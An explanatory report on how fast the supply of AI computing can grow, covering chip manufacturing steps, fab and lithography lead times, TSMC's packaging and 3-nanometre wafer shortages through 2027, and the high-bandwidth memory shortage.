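# Chip factories, lithography machines and AI forecasts: how fast the supply of AI computing can grow

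## How AI chips are made, and how long it takes to make more

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Examples include Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These companies design their chips and hire manufacturers, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. TSMC's factories, called fabs, print circuits on discs of silicon. Other firms supply the memory and the printing machines.

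Forecasts of AI progress often look two to five years ahead and depend on an assumption, stated or not, about how much computing AI developers will have by then. For the first two years, existing fabs and those close to opening limit how much the supply of chips can grow, because a new fab takes two to three years to build and one or two more to reach high output. Nearer the fifth year, a decision to build today can make a large difference to supply. Growth also depends heavily on which step of production is short of capacity.

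### From blank wafer to data centre

Work on an AI accelerator begins well before manufacturing. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said in January that the company now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance. During that time, a designer such as Nvidia designs the circuit for one particular manufacturing process. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint on market concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) reports that three firms hold 74 percent of the market for chip-design software and that Nvidia holds about 86 percent of the market for AI accelerators.

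Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a fab makes many chips at once. Five firms sell 90 percent of the world's wafers, according to Akimitsu's figures. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month.

The wafer enters the fab's nearly dust-free cleanroom and goes through thousands of steps that add and remove thin layers of material. The critical step is lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel estimates that lithography makes up about 30 percent of the cost of an advanced processor chip. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks fabs and data centres. The fab first coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of a mask, which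 works like a stencil, onto a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres, moves to the next rectangle, and repeats this dozens of times until it has covered the wafer. One printing of a layer across the whole wafer is called an exposure pass. Other machines then etch the wafer, deposit material on it and clean it before it returns for its next layer, which has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

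By Patel's count, a wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process goes through about 70 layers of lithography. Roughly 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The rest use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), an older and cheaper method. "3-nanometre" is the name of a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, and no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. Processors made on the newest nodes are called advanced logic, which TSMC defines as 7 nanometres and below. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's advanced-node production.

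When the last layer is finished, the wafer holds a grid of dies, the small rectangles that will become chips. The manufacturer tests them, saws the wafer apart and throws away the dies that fail. The share that works is called the yield. Accelerators have unusually large dies, so fewer fit on a wafer, and a given number of defects ruins a larger fraction of them than it would on a wafer of phone chips.

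A working die still lacks memory. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make essentially all of it in their own fabs, and Akimitsu puts the largest one's share at about 57 percent. Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks into one unit. TSMC's method is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and Akimitsu puts the company's share of this step at about 90 percent.

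Finished accelerators go into servers, which are mounted in racks in a data centre, where large models run across many chips at once. Patel says the Chinese developer DeepSeek split one model across 160 chips to serve its users. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of this data-centre capacity, and Akimitsu puts their combined share of the cloud infrastructure market at 63 percent.

Each accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits how many can be made. Economists call this input the binding constraint. Epoch AI estimated how much of each input the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. These companies used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory, rather than logic, were the main limits on production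 that year. The estimate relies on chip sales that Epoch AI inferred from company revenues, but modest errors would not close the gap between 90 and 12 percent.

### Lead times

A lead time is the time from a decision or an order to usable output. TSMC (2026), which builds most of the advanced fabs, told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, which means bringing the lines to high volume at an acceptable yield. A new node takes longer because the technology has to be developed first. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity for it and ramp it up. TSMC plans to put A14 into volume production in 2028.

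The evidence on lithography machines is less direct. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2026 that much of the company's order intake was for 2028, which implies well over a year between order and delivery. Part of that wait is due to customers ordering early to reserve a place, so ASML needs less time than that to build one machine. But customers can't use an EUV machine as soon as it arrives, because ASML takes it apart for shipping, and Patel says that reassembling and testing it at the customer's fab takes many months.

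| Step | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Under a year; eight months in Amazon's fastest cases | Patel |
| Fab construction | Two to three years | TSMC; Patel gives the same range |
| Lithography machine, order to delivery | Over a year | Inferred from ASML's orders for 2028 |
| Ramp-up of a new fab, including yield improvement | Another one to two years | TSMC |
| New node, from development to high volume | Five to seven years | TSMC |
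| Logic die | Made about 16 weeks before the chip ships | Epoch AI, a model assumption |
| Packaging | Takes place about 8 weeks before the chip ships | Epoch AI, a model assumption |

The times in the column overlap, so adding them all up would be meaningless. Chipmakers order machines while the building is under construction, and the years for a new node already include construction and ramp-up. Epoch AI counts both production times back from the shipping date, so the 16 weeks include the 8. It treats both times as uncertain ranges, and its related data set, *AI Chip Components*, gives 12 weeks for logic. With either figure, a fab that switches a production line to AI chips can affect shipments within months.

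Construction and ramp-up happen one after the other and together take three to five years. In January 2026, when TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, Wei said the money would add "almost none" to output in 2026 and a little in 2027. The company was looking to 2028 and 2029 for larger gains. TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows a similar delay. The building was complete by January 2026, and TSMC scheduled the installation of machines for that year. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the start of high-volume production, at least a year and a half after the building was finished, even though TSMC had already brought the schedule forward.

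Wei has a reason to emphasize how long fabs take. He gave the April figures when asked about a potential competitor, the Terafab chip factory that Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX. Musk is aiming for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. That would be faster than TSMC's usual pace, even though Musk's companies have never run an advanced fab. Musk called the dates very uncertain, according to Observer. Until Terafab or someone else meets such a schedule, TSMC's range is the better guide. TSMC also applies that range to its own spending, where it has no motive to make the returns look distant.

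The time needed to improve yield is harder to measure than construction time, because the work starts before production and continues for years after production begins. TSMC said in July 2026 that a test memory circuit on its A14 node, which is due to enter volume production in 2028, already yielded close to 90 percent. A full accelerator die is much larger and less regular than a memory circuit, so its yield can't be assumed to match. The 2-nanometre node gives some idea of the pace once production begins. It entered high-volume production at the end of 2025 and contributed 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to Observer, 8 percent in the third. Those percentages reflect prices and newly installed machines as well as yield, so the table has one row for the whole ramp-up.

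TSMC also has quicker ways to increase wafer output than building new fabs. It has been converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work, letting lines at neighbouring nodes support one another, and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. Wei named productivity as the focus for 2026 and 2027. These measures can add only a limited amount of output, a constraint that new fabs don't share, but they make up most of what TSMC can change within a two-year forecast.

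### The four factors of yearly output

One piece of accounting ties these delays to the quantity that AI forecasters care about:

> yearly AI compute output = wafers made × share going to AI × working chips per wafer × computing capacity per chip

This equation is true by definition, so using it to make a forecast requires values for all four factors. Epoch AI does much the same calculation in reverse, dividing the number of chips sold by the number of dies that fit on a wafer and by the yield to get the number of wafers those sales must have used. The wafers here are logic wafers. Memory and packaging act as limits. If HBM runs short, for example, chip designers cannot turn extra logic wafers into accelerators, and the share going to AI stays below what the fabs could supply.

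Because these factors multiply, moderate changes compound. Suppose that in one year wafer output grows by 20 percent, the AI share of wafers doubles from 12 to 24 percent, better yields add 5 percent more working chips per wafer, and a new design raises computing capacity per chip by 50 percent. The total AI computing capacity produced would grow 3.8-fold. If the AI share stayed at 12 percent, it would grow 1.9-fold.

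A forecaster who saw only the total might extend the 3.8 into the following years. But the share cannot exceed 100 percent. Starting from 12 percent, it can double three times, to 96, and then this source of growth is gone. Raising AI output in this way, by taking capacity from phones, PCs and other products, is reallocation. It works fast because the fabs and machines already exist, though contracts slow it down. By Patel's account, Google went to TSMC for more capacity in late 2025 and heard that it might get 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. (Patel admits that he pieced this story together from supply-chain data.)

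How much more capacity AI chips can take from other products depends on which wafers are counted. Epoch AI's 12 percent refers to all 3- to 5-nanometre production in 2025 and would leave room for about an eightfold increase. Patel thinks the shift from consumer products to AI is almost over, since Nvidia has become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. His interviewer cited SemiAnalysis figures that give Nvidia around 70 percent or more of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, and a 70 percent share can grow by a factor of only 1.4. Both can be true, because a chip designed for the 3-nanometre process can't immediately use room on the 5-nanometre lines. The practical limit is also below 100 percent, because ordinary processors (CPUs) are made on advanced wafers too, and in July 2026 Wei described rising demand for them inside AI data centres.

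The other factors change on different schedules. Wafer output rises slowly through productivity gains, then jumps when a new fab ramps up, three to five years after the decision to build it. Yield rises during the ramp and levels off as it nears 100 percent. Packaging yield is already close to that limit. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reported a yield above 98 percent for CoWoS packages 5.5 times the size of a single lithography exposure.

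Computing capacity per chip has no such limit in sight. It rises with each new design, and Patel speaks of Nvidia tripling or quadrupling performance every two years. Some of that gain comes from using more silicon per chip. Blackwell joins two dies in one unit and the planned Rubin Ultra joins four, so each wafer yields fewer finished chips. Forecasters who include the higher capacity per chip but not the lower number of chips per wafer count the same silicon twice and overestimate the total supply of computing capacity.

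### Output and stock

Yearly output is the AI computing capacity made in a year. The stock is the total capacity in use at a given moment. It equals last year's stock, plus the year's output once data centres have installed it, minus the capacity that owners have retired.

The stock of installed chips can grow even when annual output does not. Suppose the stock is 100 units, output stays at 100 units a year and no chips are retired. The stock reaches 200 after one year, 300 after two and 400 after three, while its annual growth rate falls from 100 percent to 50 and then 33. A shortage that holds chip production flat therefore slows the growth of available computing without stopping it. Even if production ended, developers would still have the chips already installed.

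While chips are scarce, retirements do little to reduce the supply, because few owners will switch off a chip they can still rent out at a profit. Patel estimates that an H100, an Nvidia chip that was already in wide use in 2023, costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy over five years, and he has seen AI developers sign new two- to three-year contracts for it at up to $2.40 an hour.

The same distinction applies to the lithography machines. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines already installed in fabs and about 70 new ones a year. The installed machines determine how many wafers the world's fabs can print in a year. ASML's yearly sales currently increase the number of installed machines by only about a quarter, so a jump in sales takes a long time to show up in the stock of AI chips.

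### What a gigawatt measures

Companies usually announce AI capacity in gigawatts, which measure the power a data centre draws when its chips are running. The number of wafers needed per gigawatt depends on the chip. For Nvidia's Rubin generation, Patel estimates that a gigawatt requires about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory.

A gigawatt can run more computing as newer chips do more work with the same power. Part of the improvement comes from the manufacturing process. TSMC expects A14 chips to use 25 to 30 percent less power than 2-nanometre chips at the same speed. If that saving applied to everything in a data centre, a gigawatt would run 33 to 43 percent more computing. The gain from the process alone is smaller because memory, networking and cooling also draw power.

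Design also contributes, sometimes far more than the process does. Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and its successor Blackwell use the same process node. Blackwell chips do raw arithmetic two or three times as fast, but Patel puts their advantage at around 20 times when serving certain large language models at 100 tokens (word fragments) per second. He attributes this mainly to faster connections between Blackwell chips. The 20-fold gain is per chip and applies only to that kind of task. Because a Blackwell chip draws more power than a Hopper chip, the gain per gigawatt is smaller.

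Two announcements of one gigawatt each, made a few years apart, can thus represent very different amounts of computing. Researchers often add up chips of different ages by converting them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100. The conversion is normally based on arithmetic speed, so it misses most of the advantage that Patel attributes to networking.

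## TSMC's shortages of packaging and 3-nanometre wafers, 2023 to 2027

Packaging was the first production step to limit the supply of AI chips after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off the current wave of data-centre building. TSMC responded by raising its CoWoS packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years. By early 2026 chip designers were short of wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre node (N3), and the company can't increase wafer supply nearly as fast.

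### Packaging capacity, 2023 to 2025

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI works from estimates by SemiWiki and TrendForce, which both follow the chip industry.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |

Based on the midpoint of each range, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Capacity here is measured in packaging wafers rather than processor wafers. Each packaging wafer carries the wiring that connects processor dies to HBM stacks, and TSMC cuts it into several finished packages.

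Patel says packaging capacity grew fast because the work is simple. Packaging starts with finished dies and memory stacks, so it doesn't repeat the 70 or so layers of lithography needed to make an N3 wafer. He also points out that CoWoS needed a new supply chain, whereas AI processors could take over fab capacity from phones and PCs. Packaging was therefore scarce early, and its capacity grew from a small base, so each new line added a large percentage.

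TSMC also spends much less on packaging than on advanced nodes. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said on the company's January 2026 call that packaging used to take less than 10 percent of capital spending. For 2026, TSMC budgeted 10 to 20 percent for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together, and 70 to 80 percent for advanced nodes.

And TSMC isn't the only company that can do the work. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, name ASE and Amkor, two contract packaging firms that have taken on CoWoS jobs, and Intel, whose rival method EMIB is finding its way into Google's and Amazon's chips. (Chiam and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, so their figures and his aren't independent of each other.)

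### What four chip designers used in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but about 12 percent of its 3- to 5-nanometre logic. It calculated these shares by dividing an estimate of what the four companies used by an estimate of world supply.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic by dividing TSMC's revenue from these nodes by estimated wafer prices and scaling the result up to the whole world, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For CoWoS, it assumed that capacity grew linearly between the year-end figures above and arrived at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from the memory maker Micron's estimates of the total market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025). Since fabs make the dies months before a chip ships, the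 logic total covers September 2024 to August 2025 instead of the calendar year. The periods for CoWoS and HBM start about two months before the calendar year.

Epoch AI then used each designer's revenue to estimate its chip sales, added Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and converted the total into wafers using die sizes, yields and the number of packages per CoWoS wafer. It gave every uncertain number a range and repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

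The result is equivalent to roughly 400,000 logic wafers and more than 500,000 CoWoS wafers. The packages took up more wafers than the logic dies because each package also has to hold the HBM stacks.

The number of chips is one of the less reliable inputs. Companies report revenue for whole business segments, so Epoch AI must assume average prices and a product mix, which is hardest in quarters when two chip generations ship at the same time. Neither the chip designers nor TSMC discloses yields or dies per wafer. The estimate also leaves out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably understates their use.

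In its related data set, Epoch AI checks whether its estimates show four companies using more CoWoS or HBM than the world supplied, which would indicate a serious error. For 2025, it puts the probability of that result at about 0 percent for CoWoS and 5 percent for HBM. Its yearly figures also agree with those of several analysts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the analysts include SemiWiki and TrendForce, from which Epoch AI took its CoWoS capacity figures.

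TSMC's accounts allow a rough check on the 12 percent. AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10 percent. If nearly all of that packaging was for accelerators, their logic wafers brought in 7 to 10 percent of total revenue. All wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres brought in 60 percent of wafer revenue, or at most about 54 percent of total revenue. Accelerators therefore accounted for roughly 13 to 19 percent of these wafers by revenue. That is a little above Epoch AI's figure, as expected, because TSMC also makes accelerators for designers that Epoch AI doesn't track.

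For CoWoS, Epoch AI compared use with capacity, so a share above 90 percent means the packaging lines were nearly full. For HBM, it compared purchases with total sales, and four buyers could account for most sales even if memory were plentiful. The case for a memory shortage therefore depends on other evidence, such as the steep rise in memory prices.

### The shortage of N3 wafers

TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, began to earn revenue in 2023, mostly from phone and PC chips. Chiam and colleagues write that the first version had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered. A revised version, N3E, uses far fewer EUV layers and costs less, and orders from Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel filled the production lines.

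AI accelerators then moved to N3 almost all at once. In 2025 most of them still used the 5-nanometre family, including Nvidia's Blackwell, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2. Google was producing its TPU v7 on N3 during 2025. Amazon started wafers for Trainium3 in early 2026, and Nvidia planned to ramp up Rubin over the year. AMD had moved early with its MI350X and kept N3 for part of the MI400. Nvidia's Vera CPU, the switches that connect its accelerators, and the signal processors for optical links also use N3. According to Patel, the 2-nanometre node (N2) was suitable only for mobile chips in early 2026, so designers had little alternative to N3.

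TSMC hadn't built enough capacity to avoid the shortage. Chiam and colleagues note that its capital spending passed its earlier peak only in 2025, three years into the boom. TSMC spent $66 billion in 2021 and 2022 together, or an average of $33 billion a year, calculated by subtracting the yearly figures it gave in January 2026 from its three- and five-year totals. Spending fell to about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, then rose to $40.9 billion in 2025. A fab begun in 2023 would have reached high output between 2026 and 2028, so TSMC was spending less in the years when new construction could have prevented the shortage.

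More money in 2026 can't quickly end the shortage because the fabs lack cleanroom space, and TSMC has to finish a building before it can install machines in it. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to remain unable to meet demand for another two years. They also expected it to run its N3 lines above 100 percent of rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some process steps to other fabs.

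They estimate that AI chips take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. Part of the increase comes from phone makers' existing plans to move some products to N2, a move the shortage is speeding up. Both percentages come from a model of planned chip launches, so a delay to a chip such as Rubin would lower them.

It is less clear whether packaging is still a limit. Chiam and colleagues described it in March as "tight but easing". They think TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around its N3 output, since it can't use packaging lines without dies to package. But in July, Wei said on TSMC's earnings call that packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. He was answering a question about Intel's EMIB, and he had an obvious reason to sound relaxed about a competitor. Still, he argued that outside packaging capacity would help TSMC sell more wafers, which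 only makes sense if packaging was holding back some wafer orders. Most likely, packaging and wafer supply were both close to their limits in mid-2026. If TSMC sizes packaging to match its wafer output, a small delay in either can make it the binding constraint.

### What phone wafers could add

Phone makers are the next largest users of N3 after AI companies. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 wafers in 2026. They also estimated how many more accelerators TSMC could make if it used some of those wafers for accelerators instead.

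| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin chips | Or extra TPU v7 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | About 22,000 | About 0.1 million | About 0.3 million |
| 25 percent | About 109,000 | About 0.7 million | About 1.5 million |

At Patel's rate of 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin, moving 25 percent of the 437,000 wafers would supply about 2 gigawatts, and moving all of them would supply about 8. Patel expects the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Each extra accelerator would also need packaging and HBM, and memory makers had little reason to offer more HBM at existing contract prices.

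The moderate case depends on weaker phone sales. Phone companies had placed orders assuming unit sales would grow by a few percent in 2026. Chiam and colleagues instead saw signs of a fall of more than 10 percent, as expensive memory pushed up the price of phones. Wei was less worried in January. He said TSMC mostly supplies high-end phones, whose buyers care less about the price of memory.

TSMC's results don't show whether phone makers gave up N3 wafers. Its smartphone revenue fell 4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as TSMC reported in July, and rose 10 percent in the third, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Those figures include the newer N2 wafers, so phone makers may have bought more of those while giving up N3 wafers.

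### How far reallocation can go

Shifting wafers from other products to AI chips can multiply the supply of AI wafers by at most 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of wafers that AI chips already use. That limit is about 8.3-fold when the share is 12 percent and 1.16-fold when it is 86 percent. Any further growth has to come from new capacity and more computing per wafer.

Ch  ipmaking capacity grows slowly by the standards of AI. SEMI (2025), the industry association for chipmakers and their suppliers, projected that worldwide capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow about 14 percent a year. It expected 982,000 wafers a month in 2025, 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028, or growth of 18 percent in 2026 and about 10 percent a year after that. SEMI published the forecast in June 2025, before TSMC's large spending increases, so the figure for 2028 may prove low. Capacity in 2026 and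 2027 has less room to change, because it depends largely on buildings that were finished or under construction.

The table below combines the two sources of wafers. In this hypothetical case, AI chips start with 12 percent of the pool and double their share each year until they use the whole pool, which itself grows by 14 percent a year. Better chip designs increase the computing per wafer by 50 percent each year.

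| Year | AI share of wafers | AI wafers, growth on the year before | AI computing made, growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | | |
| 1 | 24% | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 2 | 48% | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 3 | 96% | 2.3-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 4 | 100% | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 5 | 100% | 1.1-fold | 1.7-fold |

Growth drops by almost half in year 4, even though chipmakers are still building fabs and designers are still improving their chips as fast as before. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend from the first three years would overestimate production in year 5 almost fourfold.

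The figures of 12 percent for 2025, 60 percent for 2026 and 86 percent for 2027 measure different things, so they do not form a single series that could place the real AI industry in this table.

| Source | What counts as AI | Out of which wafers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Accelerators from four designers | World output at 3 to 5 nanometres | About 12% in 2025 |
| Chiam and colleagues | Accelerators, their host CPUs and networking chips | N3 output only | Just under 60% in 2026, 86% in 2027 |

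SEMI's growth rate applies to yet another pool, since it includes 7-nanometre capacity. Multiplying 1.16 by 1.14 suggests that an 86 percent share leaves room for only roughly 1.3-fold growth in a year, but N3 capacity could grow faster or slower than the total for 7 nanometres and below.

A forecaster's limit can be too high or too low depending on which pool of wafers it counts. The eightfold limit is too high for the newest accelerators, which can't use 5-nanometre lines as they stand. The 1.16-fold limit is too low for forecasts beyond 2027, because accelerators will eventually move to N2. Phone chips take up much of that node's early output, so AI companies will have a new pool to draw on. SEMI expected capacity at 2 nanometres and below to rise from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. But the total supply across all advanced nodes is finite, and every wafer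 that moves from phones to AI uses up part of it.

### Why suppliers build less than buyers request

Patel says chip suppliers are cautious because they have lived through booms that ended in busts, and because few of them expect as much AI demand as OpenAI and Anthropic do. People in the industry keep telling his firm that its forecasts are too high, and when one turns out right, they say the same about the next year's. So each company builds somewhat less than its customer wants, and in some cases half as much.

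These cuts multiply along the supply chain. Suppose AI developers want 100 units of computing, and Nvidia, TSMC, the makers of fab machines and their parts suppliers each plan for 90 percent of what the customer above them requests. The parts suppliers then prepare for about 66 units, which limits the total supply even though each company made only a small cut. Changes in the developers' plans also take time to reach the parts suppliers.

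Wei said on TSMC's July call that he believes every customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three cloud companies each honestly expect to win half of the same market, their combined orders will come to 150 percent of demand. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate. It questions its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them, and it checks the progress of data centres to make sure that its chips won't end up in storage.

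TSMC also bears much of the cost if the orders turn out to be too high. In January, when the budget for 2026 stood at $52 billion to $56 billion, Wei told analysts that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". Overbuilding gets more expensive with each node. Huang said on the same TSMC call that a given monthly capacity costs substantially more to build at 2 nanometres than at 3, and that A14 will cost more again. Building too little is less dangerous for TSMC, because customers have few other suppliers and its fabs stay full.

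Customers can take on part of the risk by making firm commitments. Patel says Nvidia offered non-cancellable orders, possibly with deposits, much earlier than Google or Amazon did, and that this is one reason it gets most of the N3 supply. He also says TSMC is keener to give Amazon wafers for Graviton, a server CPU, than for Trainium, because it expects CPU demand to be more stable.

TSMC's doubts about AI demand plausibly explain the shortages of 2023 and 2024, when its spending fell below its earlier level during an AI boom. They explain the 2026 shortage less well, because TSMC has raised its budget and Wei now expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he won't rule out a dip. He still discounts what customers tell him, which suggests that better evidence of AI demand would shrink the gap between their requests and TSMC's capacity but not close it.

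TSMC has also underestimated its own sales. In January it forecast that its 2026 revenue would grow by close to 30 percent. It had raised that forecast to slightly over 40 percent by July and to 44 percent by October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Revenue depends on prices and product mix as well as wafers, so these revisions don't directly measure how far capacity planning fell short.

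A slump remains possible. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the largest buyers slowed their spending. He cited higher funding costs or a decision by AI labs to develop new models more slowly as possible causes. Fab planners have to allow for both over several years.

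### TSMC's results and plans in October 2026

On 15 October 2026, TSMC reported third-quarter revenue of $46.72 billion, 41 percent more than a year earlier. Its 3-nanometre process (N3) accounted for 33 percent of wafer revenue, up from 30 percent in the second quarter. Market Business News gives a forecast of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in revenue for the fourth quarter.

Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, the range it had set in July. It had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September and would have to spend another $19 billion to $23 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that range. That is well above the $15.7 billion it spent in the second quarter, its highest quarterly total so far that year.

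The supply of equipment may make that difficult. In July, Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to TSMC's expansion. In October, he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply but said TSMC had worked with its suppliers well in advance, according to Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of the call on the news site Wallstreetcn. The company declined to give a budget for 2027. Analysts expected about $75 billion on average, while Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

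TSMC now has nearly 20 fabs under construction, counting packaging plants. It expects yearly capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. For N3 it has departed from its usual practice, which is to stop adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target. Wei said that TSMC had no intention to "leave food on the table for others", a phrase quoted in English in the United Daily News' *台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Zhang gives these dates for the start of volume production on N3:

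| New N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

The additional Tainan fab would go from announcement to production in well under two years, although TSMC says construction alone takes two to three years, so TSMC had presumably prepared the site, or even begun building, before the announcement. None of the four fabs will produce at full volume when it opens. If their ramp-ups take the usual one to two years, most of the new N3 capacity will arrive in 2028 and 2029.

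## The memory shortage

New N3 fabs won't lead to more accelerators without more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. Its three makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, also produce nearly all ordinary DRAM, and in 2026 they couldn't meet demand for either. Average DRAM prices more than quadrupled in a year, and none of the three expects the shortage to end before 2029.

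### Why AI processors need HBM

To produce each token of an answer, an accelerator has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory. It also reads the key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far. If the data arrive too slowly, the processor sits idle. The memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, therefore matters as well as its capacity.

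A chip connects to memory through its edges, which have limited space. Patel compares how much data two kinds of memory can deliver through about 13 millimetres of edge. An HBM4 stack, the kind in Nvidia's Rubin, has 2,048 data lines that each carry about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of 2.5 terabytes a second. DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers, fits 64 or 128 lines into the same space, each carrying up to 8 billion bits a second, for a total of 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. Reading 100 gigabytes takes about 0.04 seconds through the HBM4 stack and 0.8 to 1.6 seconds through DDR5.

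Designers could still use ordinary DRAM and accept slower models, but Patel thinks few customers would want them. He estimates that Anthropic could already cut the price of one of its models by a factor of four or five by running it at half speed on its existing HBM chips, but it doesn't offer that option. His argument weakens as HBM gets more expensive. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) mentions one company, Majestic Labs, that is designing AI systems around large pools of cheaper memory.

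### Why HBM uses so many wafers

Memory makers build HBM by stacking DRAM dies, 12 to 16 of them in Micron's case, and wiring them together vertically. The wiring takes up room on each die that could otherwise store data. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 98 percent chance of working, 78 percent of 12-layer stacks would work, and 72 percent of 16-layer stacks.

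Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio approaches four as the industry moves to HBM4 in 2026. Micron's business chief, Sumit Sadana, also gave a ratio of three to one in January, according to Mint's *AI memory prices may shoot up by 55% in 2026* (2026). The ratio will probably keep rising. Samsung said in October that the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, according to 권's *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (2026).

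Moving wafers to HBM shrinks the total supply of memory because each wafer then yields fewer bits. If makers switch 12 out of every 100 DRAM wafers to HBM, and an HBM wafer yields a quarter as many bits as an ordinary one, those 12 wafers produce as many bits as 3 did before. Total output falls by 9 percent.

Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9 percent of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026. Producing that much would take 22 to 28 percent of all DRAM wafers. Since four AI chip designers already buy over 90 percent of the world's HBM, they can't get much more by outbidding other HBM customers. Any large increase has to come from new fabs or from wafers now used for ordinary DRAM.

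AI servers need ordinary DRAM too. Nvidia's Vera CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. HBM per accelerator is also growing. Rubin has 50 percent more than Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin.

### From slump to shortage

Memory prices slumped in 2022 and 2023, when demand for PCs and phones fell after the pandemic. Patel says memory makers lost money in 2023 and decided not to build new fabs. Prices recovered slowly, and the business didn't become very profitable again until 2025.

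Demand from AI was already growing by then. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, need large key-value caches. Patel says this demand took about a year to show up in memory prices, and the makers took another three to six months to start building fabs. Because a fab takes about two years to build, he expects no significant new ones until late 2027 or 2028.

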